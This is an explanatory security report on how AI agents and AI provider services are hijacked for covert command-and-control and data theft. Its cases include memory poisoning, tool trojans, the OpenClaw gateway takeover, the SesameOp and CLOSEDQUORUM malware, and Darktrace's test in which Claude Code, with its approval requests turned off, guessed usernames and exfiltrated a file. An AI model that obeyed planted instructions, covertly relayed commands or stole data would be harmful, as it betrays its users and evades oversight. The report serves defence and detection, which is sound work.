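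Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, did measure them. They ran OpenClaw with live Gmail and Stripe accounts and tried to plant false information in its memory and identity files. In a later session, they made a request that would lead to harm if the agent relied on that information. One false memory, for example, made an unauthorised payment look routine. They counted a success only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The second figure in each pair below is the success rate once the text was in place:

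| Model | Memory: text accepted | Memory: harmful action followed | Identity files: text accepted | Identity files: harmful action followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100.0% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 88.3% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 84.2% | 96.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.5% | 60.0% | 65.4% | 60.8% |

Without planted text, the harmful actions succeeded in 10% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. Acceptance rates may be lower for attacks that start from a stranger's web page, because the researchers sent their prompts through Telegram, which an owner would use. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, planted text made these agents much easier to misuse, and even the most resistant one obeyed it more than half the time.

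Whether a 60% success rate is enough depends on the job. Suppose an agent obeys with probability 0.6 on each attempt, independently of the others. An attacker who needs at least one success in five check-ins will get it with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. A job with five steps that must all work the first time succeeds with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Each check-in also risks discovery. If that risk is 1%, a channel with 48 check-ins a day has a 62% chance of lasting a day and a 3% chance of lasting a week.

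In practice, earlier attempts affect later ones. Rehberger suspects that an agent that has followed the planted steps many times comes to treat them as what its user wants, which would help the attacker. But an agent that records its discovery of the attack in memory could become harder for the attacker to control from then on.

Once Zenity's team could run code, they used their control of the agent to install Sliver, a conventional C2 program, and the agent's limits no longer constrained them. Brodt and colleagues found the same pattern in most attacks that achieved code execution. Control through plain language is more flexible and easier to obtain than control through code, but less dependable. An attacker who can use both will probably use code to maintain the connection and the model for work that requires judgement.

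Defences that rely on the model's judgement work less well against attacks that use programs, because a program can run without the model examining it. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a safety checklist to work through before each action. The success rate of attacks through memory fell from 89.2% to 17.5%, and through identity files from 85.4% to 9.2%. Attacks through skills, which can contain programs as well as text, fell only from 88.5% to 63.8%.

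### Tool trojans

A tool trojan takes the model out of the control cycle altogether. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldNet*, define one by comparing it with the honest tool it imitates. Let *t₀* be the honest tool and *t* the trojan. Both have the same interface *I*, meaning the name, description and input format that the model sees, and both return the same output *O* for every input *x*:

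*I(t) = I(t₀)* and *O(t, x) = O(t₀, x)*

The only difference is that running *t* also performs a hidden action, such as sending a file to an outsider or checking for commands. For example, the email tool that blind-copies an outsider still returns its usual confirmation, so its output gives the model no sign of the extra recipient.

Tool poisoning, unlike a trojan, works through the model. A poisoned tool's description or response contains instructions for the model to follow, so a scanner that reads this text might detect them. The same scanner would not detect a trojan, so Yuan and colleagues look for trojans in network traffic.

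An attacker can deliver a trojan by publishing a copy of a popular tool, taking over a maintainer's account or tampering with a package the tool uses. Installing the tool gives the attacker both entry and persistence. The trojan's code runs with the user's permissions each time the agent calls the tool, so it may contact the attacker at irregular intervals that depend on the agent's work. If the agent rarely uses the tool, contact is also rare, unless the code starts a separate process that keeps running.

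VirusTotal (2026) found such a process in an OpenClaw skill called better-polymarket. The skill opened an interactive command line for an attacker at a fixed IP address. The connection could stay open after the agent finished its task and exited, so stopping the agent would not have stopped the attacker. A defender might see a background process with an open connection to a bare IP address and no current task to explain it. Ending the process or breaking the connection cuts off the attacker's access, at least until something runs the skill again.

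Researchers found more than 1,000 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public marketplace in February 2026, according to Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026). The skills installed backdoors and programs that steal passwords. In a review of OpenClaw that month, MITRE (2026) rated supply-chain attacks through third-party skills as "Realized" but the poisoning of an agent's memory only as "Demonstrated".

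Some tools run on their provider's server instead of the user's machine. Hidden code in one of these tools can forward whatever the agent sends it. The forwarding creates no further traffic on the user's network, so a defender watching the agent's machine would see only its normal connection to the tool. Yuan and colleagues exclude this case from their study.

### Taking over the agent's control interface

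Users talk to OpenClaw through its gateway, a WebSocket server on the user's computer. By default, the gateway listens only on localhost, also called loopback, an address that other machines cannot reach. OpenClaw's developers treated connections from localhost as trustworthy, but the user's web browser runs on the same computer, and so do the scripts in every page it opens.

For ordinary web requests, the browser's same-origin policy stops a page from one site from fully interacting with another. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* explains that browsers do not apply this policy to WebSocket connections, so the server has to check the Origin header itself. OpenClaw's server accepted connections from every site.

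According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a crafted link could make OpenClaw's control page send its login token to an attacker's server. The attacker could then connect to the gateway through the victim's browser, change the agent's security settings and run commands. Restricting the gateway to localhost did not prevent this, because the browser ran on the same machine.

Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw. According to SonicWall, the new origin rules accept pages from the gateway's own host, local pages that connect to a local address, and sites on a configured list. Programs other than browsers can forge the Origin header, so the gateway needs authentication as well.

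In late February, Oasis Security showed that both protections still had gaps. The origin check did not cover some types of client. The gateway did not limit or log wrong passwords from localhost, and it approved new devices from that address without asking the user. A malicious page could guess the password, register as a trusted device and send messages to the agent as if it were the owner. Oasis Security's test page made hundreds of guesses a second without the user seeing anything.

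Oasis Security presents this as a takeover that any website could carry out. OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) describes the flaw as serious but conditional, because the user must have chosen password login and a password that someone could guess. At 500 guesses a second, trying a list of 100,000 common passwords takes 200 seconds, while guessing a random 128-bit token would take about 10²⁸ years on average. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. The fix extended the origin check to all direct browser connections, limited wrong guesses from localhost and stopped silently approving browser-based devices.

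Two more gaps appeared in March. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) reports that the gateway skipped its origin check for requests that came through a trusted proxy, so a malicious page could inherit the proxy's login and gain administrator access. Version 2026.3.11 fixed this. OSV's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026) reports that before version 2026.3.31, attackers could also use fake device tokens to get around the limit on password guesses.

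These attacks give a firewall little to detect because the connection between the page and the gateway stays inside the computer. The only outside traffic may be the browser's connection to an unfamiliar website. A newly registered device or a changed security setting on the host is better evidence. The attacker loses this route when the user closes the page. To keep control after that, the attacker would have to use the session to set up something else, such as a heartbeat instruction.

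Some owners had exposed their gateways directly to the internet, where an attacker could reach them without going through a browser. McCauley and colleagues found more than 17,000 such gateways, about a third of which were running versions from before the fix for the crafted-link flaw.

Browser makers have since begun to close the route through web pages. According to a longer paper from Oasis Security (2026), in early 2026 Chrome, Edge and most Firefox configurations let a secure web page open a WebSocket to localhost without telling the user, while Safari blocked it. Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 147* (2026) announced that such connections trigger a permission prompt from 7 April. The prompt also protects other local agents whose developers left out the origin check, if the user refuses permission.

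## Channels that run through trusted online services

Zenity Labs' attack on OpenClaw used Telegram as a relay service, which is a legitimate online service that both sides of a channel communicate through so that the victim never contacts the attacker's own server. Attackers have used email, file-sharing and chat services this way for years. Since 2025, attackers and security researchers have also used the services of AI providers, which agents contact all day.

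### The relay pattern

In a conventional channel, the compromised machine connects to a server that the attacker runs. A defender who learns the server's address can block it and search old logs for other machines that contacted it. A relay keeps that address out of the victim's traffic:

1. The attacker leaves an order at the service, in a document, message or file.
2. The compromised machine checks that place at intervals and collects the order.
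3. The machine carries out the order and leaves the result at the same service.
4. The attacker collects the result.

A dead drop is a place where one side leaves data for the other to collect, so the two sides never connect to each other and need not be online at the same time. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face used dead drops.

In a campaign that Google exposed in February 2026, the GRIDTIDE malware received commands and moved files through ordinary calls to the Google Sheets API. The campaign targeted at least 53 organisations in 42 countries, including telecoms operators and government bodies, according to *UNC2814 “GRIDTIDE” Cyber-Espionage Campaign Against Global Telecoms*, an advisory from Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA. Google points out that attackers who use a product this way rely on it working correctly, not on a flaw in it. An AI provider's API can serve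 the same purpose if it stores text or files.

### SesameOp, a backdoor that used OpenAI as a mailbox

The best-documented real case is SesameOp, malware that Microsoft described in November 2025. Microsoft's incident response team found it in July 2025 while investigating a break-in at an unnamed organisation, where the attackers had already been inside for several months. They had set up web shells (scripts that run commands for whoever contacts them) on internal servers, along with hidden processes that passed commands to these shells. The hidden processes ran inside utilities from Visual Studio, Microsoft's software for programmers. The attackers had altered these utilities to load malicious libraries.

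The investigators then searched for other Visual Studio utilities that were loading unusual libraries. They found more files, including SesameOp, a backdoor that could connect this internal network of shells to the outside. Microsoft concluded that the attackers wanted long-term access for espionage.

The SesameOp malware communicated through OpenAI's Assistants API, which developers used to build custom AI agents called Assistants. The API stored each Assistant's name, description and messages. The malware carried an API key for an OpenAI account, where each infected machine registered under its own name. The machine then checked the account's list of Assistants to see whether to wait or collect a command. After running a command locally, it posted the result as a message and created a new Assistant to signal that the result was ready. The attackers could also change how long the malware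 waited between checks.

The malware compressed and encrypted both commands and results before sending them. A proxy that decrypted the TLS connection would have found them still encrypted, and so would OpenAI if it had looked at the stored messages.

SesameOp was ordinary malware that used an AI company's servers for storage. OpenAI's review confirmed that the account it used had made only limited API calls and had not interacted with any model. One of its components had "OpenAIAgent" in its name but contained no agent software, and the attackers did not hijack anyone's agent. SesameOp therefore fits MITRE's "AI Service API" entry rather than its "AI Agent" entry.

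After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI disabled the API key and account it believed the attackers had used. At the time of the report, OpenAI planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026. Retiring it would end this method, but attackers could use other services that store text instead.

### Darktrace's test with Claude memory stores

The security company Darktrace used a memory store as a relay for a real agent, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, in a laboratory test published on 12 November 2026 as *Living off the AI*. A memory store is a collection of text files that agents can use to remember things between sessions. Zorz (2026), in *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*, reports that Anthropic built memory stores for its Claude Managed Agents service. Darktrace found that anyone with a suitable key could add a memory store to an organisation's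 workspace, even if the organisation did not use Claude Managed Agents.

The test assumed that the attacker had already compromised a developer's machine and found the developer's Claude credentials on it. It then went through the following steps on a simulated company network:

1. A small program found Claude Code on a Linux machine, collected the credentials and set up a background service that kept starting new Claude Code processes, with the usual requests for the user's approval turned off.
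2. Each new process recorded a check-in in the memory store, read its next job there, carried it out and wrote back the result.
3. The operator read the result and wrote another job in plain English.

The agent stole a 1 GB file in nine jobs. It mapped the network and found employees' names and a password on an open file server. It then generated 190 possible usernames and tried the password with them until it found the matching account. It used that account to access shared folders and download the file, which it uploaded in three pieces to Anthropic's Files API, a service for storing files that Claude can use.

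In the test, the jobs, results and stolen file all travelled through the same Anthropic address that Claude Code uses to reach the model. The file went to Anthropic's servers first, so no connection to an attacker's server appeared on the victim's network.

The technique did not depend on a flaw in Claude's platform, and Darktrace had not seen anyone use it in a real attack. The company tested only that platform. Tim Bazalgette, its chief AI officer, told Zorz that the memory stores are specific to Claude, although OpenAI has an equivalent of the file-upload service.

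The technique is less alarming than the headline "remote-controlled implant" suggests, because it requires a compromised machine. An attacker who can run programs and install a background service on a developer's machine could install conventional malware instead. This technique helps the attacker avoid notice, because the traffic comes from a program that belongs on the machine and goes to that program's usual destination. The attacker can also let the model choose individual commands.

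### Check Point's test with web-browsing assistants

A service can also relay messages without storing them. In *AI in the Middle* (February 2026), researchers at the security company Check Point used the web versions of Microsoft Copilot and xAI's Grok as relays. Both assistants could fetch web pages and accepted questions from visitors who had not logged in.

The researchers set up a website disguised as a Siamese cat fan club. They wrote a test program for the infected machine that opened one of the assistants in a hidden browser window and asked it to summarise a page on the site. The page's URL contained information about the infected machine, and the page contained a command. The assistant fetched the page and included the command in its summary. The program read the summary and ran the command, which in the demonstration opened the Windows calculator.

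The assistant fetched the page from its provider's servers, so the victim's firewall would have detected only a visit to Copilot or Grok. Neither service would fetch pages from bare IP addresses or over unencrypted HTTP, and some safeguards were meant to block obviously sensitive data, but the researchers got around these restrictions.

Unlike a dead drop, this method requires a server run by the attacker. The assistant's provider can see the server's address and could refuse to fetch pages from it. The victim's security team won't find the address in an ordinary firewall log. But the test program included the page's address in its request to the assistant, so the team could find it by decrypting that traffic or examining the program.

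Check Point demonstrated the technique on its own equipment and reported it to Microsoft and xAI. Its shorter account, *Using AI for Covert Command and Control Channels*, calls it a "potential future attack technique".

### CLOSEDQUORUM, which lets commercial models choose

In SesameOp and both demonstrations, a person still wrote the orders. CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that Cisco's security research group Talos described on 22 September 2026, lets commercial language models choose each action. It can query up to four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google (Fetterman, 2026, *The Closed Quorum*). Each model votes for the next action, and the program carries out the winning one. It is built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

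The models choose from a short list of actions that includes stealing data, hiding code inside another program and making the infection permanent, according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026). The list also includes "move", but the copy that Talos examined had no working code for it. DeepSeek's vote breaks ties, and if every model fails to answer, the program waits and tries again.

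CLOSEDQUORUM uses the AI models' answers in place of orders from the attacker, so it isn't strictly a relay. Its traffic still looks similar to a relay's at the firewall, because the infected machine connects to well-known companies and doesn't need a C2 server run by the attacker.

Evidence that CLOSEDQUORUM works is limited. Talos confirmed the decision loop by reading the program's code, and found development versions built to include API keys. The version in public circulation had placeholders instead of keys, so Talos never observed a complete run. It also has not confirmed that anyone has used the program against a victim. Traces in the file connected its developer to posts on criminal forums about stolen payment cards.

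Using several models partly protects the malware against refusals. If each of four models independently failed to answer half the time, at least one would answer in about 94% of rounds (1 − 0.5⁴). But the failures would probably not be independent, since if one provider's model classifies a request as malicious, the others may too. Fetterman also lists rate limits, badly formed answers and dependence on commercial APIs among the design's weaknesses.

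A program that contacts an AI provider may still have a conventional C2 channel. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes malware that Talos found in the wild and reported in October 2026. The malware can send prompts to OpenAI from the victim's machine, for example to analyse stolen data, but it takes its commands from the attacker's own servers. It connects to them by secure WebSocket and falls back on HTTP polling every 250 milliseconds, which would amount to 345,600 requests a day. Blocking OpenAI would stop the prompts but leave the control channel working, so a defender who finds unexplained AI traffic should also look for a second destination.

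### Why domain reputation fails

Many security products rate a domain by its age, its owner and whether malware has used it before. This works against a server that an attacker rented last week. It can't identify a relay, because the domain belongs to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and so has a good rating and a genuine certificate. Blocking the domain would stop the channel, but also everyone's legitimate use of the service. An allowlist that includes the provider also lets the relay through.

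AI agents make these channels harder to detect. A single connection to OpenAI from an accounting server with no AI software would be a good reason to investigate, but an agent on a developer's laptop may contact its model provider thousands of times a day, at any hour and with large uploads. A defender there has to look for differences within the traffic to a single provider.

Three kinds of evidence can still help: the process that makes the connection, the account or key it uses, and the pattern of its calls. Their value varies from case to case:

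| Case | Process that connects | Account or key | Pattern of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | An altered Visual Studio utility | A key built into the malware | Reads and writes stored items, never uses a model |
| Claude memory stores | Claude Code, started by an unfamiliar background service | The victim's own key | Regular use of a memory store, then large file uploads |
| Copilot and Grok | An unfamiliar program with a hidden browser window | None | Repeated requests to summarise pages on one site |
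| CLOSEDQUORUM | An unfamiliar Windows program | Keys built into the malware | Queries several providers in turn |

The program making the connection is the most useful evidence for detecting malware such as SesameOp. Microsoft published a search that lists every program connecting to OpenAI's API, with the number of connections, devices and days for each. In a large company, most entries would be browsers, coding tools and other familiar software on many machines. A programmer's utility that had contacted OpenAI from one server every day for two months would be easy to spot. The search needs monitoring software on each machine.

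Identifying the connecting program would reveal much less in Darktrace's scenario, where that program was the real Claude Code. The defender would need to see what had started it. A developer normally starts a coding agent from a terminal or an editor, whereas the background service in Darktrace's scenario kept launching new copies with approval requests turned off. Some companies run agents unattended on purpose, so this evidence is only useful if someone keeps a record of which machines are supposed to run them that way.

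Checking which API key a request uses requires decrypting the traffic or having access to application logs. If a company has its own OpenAI account, a request that uses a different account's key is worth investigating, though it may only come from an employee using a personal account. The check fails if the attacker has stolen the company's own key, as in Darktrace's test, but the company can then look for the activity in its own account.

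The pattern of calls is harder for the attacker to disguise. Nearly all legitimate programs that contact a model provider do so to use a model, but SesameOp never used one. In Darktrace's test, the calls to a memory store would have stood out in an organisation that did not use Managed Agents. The file uploads might also have been noticeable, because three uploads averaging more than 300 MB would not look like prompts. The daily total might still look normal. Assuming a long prompt contains about 800 kilobytes of text, 1 GB equals 1,250 such prompts, which a busy team could send in a day.

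Combining network and host evidence reduces false alarms, and Decipher reports that Talos recommends this for CLOSEDQUORUM. Many legitimate programs contact one of the services CLOSEDQUORUM uses, but far fewer contact several of them and also either read the Windows memory that holds login secrets or inject code into other programs.

Defenders can also find some of this malware before it runs. A program that calls an AI service usually contains traces such as the provider's address, the start of an API key or the text of a prompt. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a Talos toolkit that searches descriptions of suspicious files for these traces without opening or running the files. Thousands of harmless programs also contain a provider's address, so the toolkit looks for combinations of traces that suggest malicious use. CLOSEDQUORUM was the first of the toolkit's finds that Talos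 published.

### The provider's logs and off switch

A relay's provider can also see which account made each call, when and from which IP address, and it can close the account. An attacker who rents a server from a careless hosting company faces less risk of being monitored or shut down, and can prepare replacements. NIK C2, for instance, has three levels of server addresses to try if some stop working.

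Providers have used this power in both real relay cases. OpenAI disabled the key and account that SesameOp used. Google shut down all the cloud projects the GRIDTIDE attackers controlled, disabled their accounts and revoked their access to the Sheets API. A single action by the provider can cut attackers off from victims who do not yet know they are infected, which no victim's firewall can do. The attackers' account may also help identify victims. SesameOp registered each infected machine by name, so its OpenAI account should have contained a list of them.

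However, the provider first has to know which account to close. OpenAI acted on SesameOp after Microsoft had found the malware on a victim's network, where the attackers had been for months. OpenAI could see the calls, but the messages were encrypted, and one account making a modest number of calls to an API built for storing messages would not have looked unusual among millions. The victim could examine the process but not the account, so neither side had all the evidence until Microsoft and OpenAI shared what they knew.

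Check Point notes that attackers have long abused services such as Gmail, Dropbox and Notion, but that the provider can normally revoke a key or suspend an account. Its own method uses a web assistant anonymously, so there is no key to revoke or account to suspend. The provider could block the attacker's website, but the attacker could then register another. Check Point therefore recommends that providers require a login for web fetching and let business customers see which outside addresses their assistants contact. Attackers could still create or steal accounts, but the provider could suspend those accounts.

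If the attacker is using a stolen key, the customer can also cut off access by revoking it, but this stops the developer's legitimate work until a new key is in place. The machine has to be cleaned or disconnected before the new key is installed, because an attacker who still controls it may steal that key as well. Bazalgette said that a standard Claude API key can access memory stores, while OAuth credentials, the tokens that a program receives when a user logs in through a browser, cannot. A company that gave its developers OAuth credentials instead would have closed the command channel in Darktrace's test.

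Bazalgette also asks whether customers can see changes to a memory store. If they can't, only the provider can notice the channel from its use of the store. Customers can now see some records. According to The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's Compliance API gives organisations transcripts of Claude Code sessions. Transcripts could be very informative in a case like Darktrace's, where the orders were in plain English and the transcripts would show the agent trying a password on one account after another. The API does not cover local settings, scripts that run automatically alongside the agent, or the use of other companies' models, so it would not have revealed SesameOp or CLOSEDQUORUM.

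Closing an account ends the channel but doesn't remove the malware. SesameOp's API key was part of its configuration, so installed copies would have lost contact when OpenAI disabled the key, unless the attackers had another way into the victim's network. They might well have had one, since they had also left web shells and other malicious processes there.

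## How continuous exfiltration differs from a single theft

In a single theft, the attacker takes a set of data once. In continuous exfiltration, the attacker keeps taking new data in the background as it appears, for days or months. If a compromised AI agent emails a customer list to a stranger and does nothing more, that is a single theft. If it also sends every later change to the list, the exfiltration is continuous. The distinction does not depend on the number of connections. Darktrace's test agent uploaded its stolen file in three pieces, but this was still a single theft because the agent took one fixed file and no later data.

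The two usually differ as follows:

| | Single theft | Continuous exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Volume per transfer | Often large, though a password fits in a web address | Usually small |
| Duration | Seconds to hours | Days to months |
| Freshness of data | Fixed at the time of the theft | Each transfer adds the latest material |
| Need for persistence | None | Something must survive restarts and the end of each conversation |
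| Chances of detection | One event, which may be conspicuous | Many events, each of them faint |
| Repair | Replace stolen credentials and limit the harm from data that nobody can replace | Close the channel first, then do the same for everything taken since it opened |

Continuous exfiltration creates many chances for detection, but they help defenders less than it might seem. If a monitoring system doesn't flag the first small upload because it looks normal, it will probably miss the next thousand for the same reason.

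### Five conditions for a leak

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a condition that applies to both kinds of theft. Data leaks only if

*S* ∧ *T* ∧ *A* ∧ *E* ∧ *R*

where ∧ means "and", and the letters stand for:

- *S*, access to a secret
- *T*, a trigger that sets off the malicious behaviour
- *A*, authority to propose or carry out the action
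- *E*, an open path out (egress)
- *R*, a receiver who can collect the result and decode it.

Matsuoka wrote this about agents with hidden malicious instructions, but it also applies to tool trojans, where the trigger may be just the agent's next call to the tool.

Breaking any one of the five conditions prevents the leak. A single theft needs them all to hold once, perhaps for a few seconds, while continuous exfiltration needs them to hold for every new batch of data. Ordinary events can end any of them. A user may disconnect an account, an update may overwrite the planted instruction, or a hosting company may shut down the attacker's server. If each condition has a 1% chance of failing permanently on any given day, independently of the others, the chance that all five still hold is about 95% after one day (0.99⁵) and about 22% after 30 days (0.99¹⁵⁰).

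The five conditions don't have to hold at the same time, because malware can store what it collects and send it later. A laptop that is offline for a weekend may upload two days of data on Monday. Similarly, blocking outbound traffic for an hour may only delay the theft by an hour.

### How small transfers add up

Suppose a compromised agent sends 50 KB to an attacker every 30 minutes. That is enough for about 8,000 words of plain English, or more with compression. The totals are:

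| Period | Transfers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 48 | 2.4 MB |
| Week | 336 | 16.8 MB |
| Year | 17,520 | 876 MB |

An alert on single transfers above 100 MB would never fire, because each transfer is only 50 KB. Lowering the threshold to 50 KB would flag much of the agent's normal traffic, including many of its calls to the model. A weekly total for each destination would show the 16.8 MB.

Whether 16.8 MB is suspicious depends on where it went. It would be hard to notice among a busy agent's uploads to its model provider, but it would look odd at a domain that nobody else in the company had contacted. Statistical detection relies on such comparisons. To stop a channel like this one, an upload limit has to cover total uploads over time.

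The half-hour interval is realistic. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two browser extensions that stole AI chats, stored them on the victim's computer, and sent them to the attackers in batches every 30 minutes.

### Why replacing a stolen credential may not help

Many services limit the damage from theft by issuing tokens that expire. If a company replaces an agent's access token every 24 hours, a thief who copies the token once can use it for at most a day, and for 12 hours on average if the theft happens at a random time. This assumes the thief cannot use the token to create a longer-lived credential, which some services allow.

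An attacker with a standing channel can take each new token. If the token is replaced daily and the channel collects data every 30 minutes, the attacker has a working token for at least 23.5 hours of every 24, or about 98% of the time. Replacing the token every hour would limit a one-time thief to at most an hour of access, but the attacker with the channel would still have a working token at least half the time. The attacker may not need to take the token out, since a compromised agent can use it from where it is already running.

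If the company issues a new token at 9:00 and leaves the channel open, the attacker has it by 9:30. As with the stolen Claude key, the company has to cut off the attacker first and then replace every credential the channel could have reached.

### A single leak through a web search tool

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested a one-time theft on more than two dozen models. The researchers built an agent that could fetch web pages and search a fictional company's internal knowledge base, which held a secret about a "Project Alpha". A user asked the agent to summarise a blog post containing text that was hidden from people but that the model would read. The text told the agent to look up the secret and include it in the address of a second web request, to the researchers' server. An attack counted as a success if the secret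 arrived there.

The researchers used 89 attack texts in 12 versions each, one original and 11 altered, for a total of 1,068 attacks per model. The results ranged from 72.4% to zero:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Not given | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 28.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33 | 8.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 14.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 | 10.1% |
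| Hermes 4 70B | 71 | 6.0% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 406 | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not given | 0.0% |

Across all the models, Rall and colleagues found no clear link between size and vulnerability. The larger model did better in three of the four families with two entries above, but much worse in the fourth, Qwen3. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, which the researchers attribute to differences in safety training. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to prioritize instructions from the developer or user over those found in tool results.

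The success rates come from a simplified test. The researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious page, whereas a real attacker would have to get the page into the agent's search results, and they added no defences beyond the model's own. They also ran each version only once, so an attacker who could keep trying might do better. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Even a low success rate leaves a model vulnerable to this kind of theft, because a thief who wants one secret needs only one success. Attacks on GPT-4.1 nano succeeded 1.2% of the time, or about 13 times.

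The attack leaves nothing behind in the agent, so the trigger stops working when the conversation ends. If the company changes Project Alpha's budget the next month, the attacker has only the old figure and must get the agent to read a malicious page again to steal the new one.

### An email tool that copied every message

The postmark-mcp package, from September 2025, was a real example of a tool trojan, which MITRE illustrates with a blind-copying email tool. Postmark sends email for other companies' software. A developer with no connection to Postmark copied its official MCP server, which lets AI assistants send email, and published the copy under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages.

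The first 15 versions worked as advertised, according to the security company Koi, which discovered the theft. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September.

All five of Matsuoka's conditions held for as long as someone used the tool. The secret was the text of the email, and the trigger was any request to send one. The tool already had the authority to send mail and a path out, so the attacker only had to add the receiver.

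The volume calculation would not have exposed this channel. The extra recipient added only a few bytes to a message the tool was already sending to Postmark, whose servers would then have delivered the copy. Traffic through the victim's firewall would have had no new destination and almost no extra data. The evidence was in the email logs, which Postmark told users of the package to check for suspicious activity.

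Estimates of the damage are rough. Koi started from about 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and counted those as 300 organisations. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, that would be 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Paubox puts the total at 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. Some of those downloads must have been of earlier, harmless versions, and one organisation can download a package many times, so Koi's estimate is probably too high.

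The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but copies already installed kept blind-copying email until users removed them. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) advised users to uninstall the package and replace any credentials sent through it. If a company had changed its passwords before uninstalling the package and its agent had emailed the new ones to staff, the attacker would have received those too.

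### Browser extensions that collect AI chats

The largest continuous cases involve browser extensions, add-on programs that can often read every page a user opens. The extensions in these cases copied users' messages to AI services and the replies. They were not AI agents, and most did not try to control one.

Koi reported in December 2025 that Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy tool, had been collecting users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other services. It found the same code in three related products. The four products' listings in the Chrome and Edge stores had just over 8 million users in total. The collection began with an automatic update on 9 July 2025, so it also affected people who had installed the tool when it didn't read their chats. It ran whether or not the VPN was connected, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension.

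It is debatable whether this was exfiltration in the strict sense of an unauthorised transfer. Urban VPN's privacy policy said that it collected AI prompts and answers and disclosed prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". Its setup screen also mentioned AI chats, but presented the monitoring as protection, and people who had installed the extension before July never saw the new wording. An employee who clicked "accept" would also rarely have had the authority to give away an employer's source code. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) reported that the extensions were no longer in the Chrome store but that the Edge versions were still available.

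There is much less doubt about the two extensions that OX Security described the same month. They imitated a legitimate AI sidebar made by AITOPIA and had about 600,000 and 300,000 users. They asked for permission to collect anonymous usage data, then took entire conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek along with the address of every open tab. Uninstalling one opened a page offering the other. G DATA's *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026) examines the more popular one under the name Smart Sidebar and reports over 400,000 users. The extension's ID is the same, so adding the two reports' figures for it would count many people twice.

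Microsoft found activity from these fake sidebars at more than 20,000 organisations. Its March 2026 analysis explains how they persisted without any of the usual malware techniques. The browser reloaded them each time it started, and a stored identifier let them resume where they had stopped. If a user had refused data collection, a later update turned it back on. After each upload, they deleted their local copy, which left investigators less to find. Both were no longer in the Chrome store when SecurityWeek published *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*.

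More cases followed in 2026. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) describes a fake ad blocker for ChatGPT that sent copies of users' conversations to a private Discord channel, which served as a relay. According to Notebookcheck, researchers in June found two working ad blockers, with about 90,000 users between them, that also recorded chats on eight AI services. The researchers named the campaign PromptSnatcher. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that its operator could target more AI services from a central server without updating the extensions. The extensions stored up to 10,000 characters of each prompt and 30,000 of each answer, so even the longest stored exchange in English would fit into one 50 KB transfer. In July, 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026) reported that an extension called Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, with about 100,000 users, was taking chats from nine services.

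Most of these figures are the stores' user counts. They measure how many people had the extension, not how many used an AI service while it was installed or how much data the operators took from each user.

Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025), in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, examined 5,551 Chrome extensions with AI-related names or descriptions, all released between January and mid-September 2025. They found 154 previously unreported malicious ones, or about 2.8%. Some of these redirected users' searches to make money rather than stealing data. Some extensions started out harmless and turned malicious in an update, as Urban VPN Proxy and postmark-mcp did, so checking a tool only at installation would miss the change.

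Chat text leaving a browser in the background is not proof of a malicious extension. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) found that, of 42 AI chat platforms' websites, 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Urban VPN's uploads went to addresses beginning with "analytics" and "stats", which would look ordinary beside such traffic.

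### Why agents raise the stakes

A chat-stealing extension gets only what passes through the chat window. An attacker who controls an agent can also reach its memory and connected accounts, which makes both a single theft and continuous exfiltration more damaging.

An agent's memory mainly increases what an attacker can take at the start. Matsuoka points out that memory can gather facts from many earlier interactions and make them all available in a single compromised run. If an agent has worked for someone for a year, the first 50 KB taken from it might include that person's travel habits, the projects they are worried about and the names of their clients.

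Connected accounts keep providing new data to steal, such as incoming email, colleagues' edits to shared documents and new calendar entries. The agent reads much of this for its normal work, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each account separately. The agent can also select and summarise what it sends. A conventional program might need to send a whole mailbox to be sure of including the important messages, while an agent can send a page of notes on the three that matter, and a smaller transfer is harder to notice.

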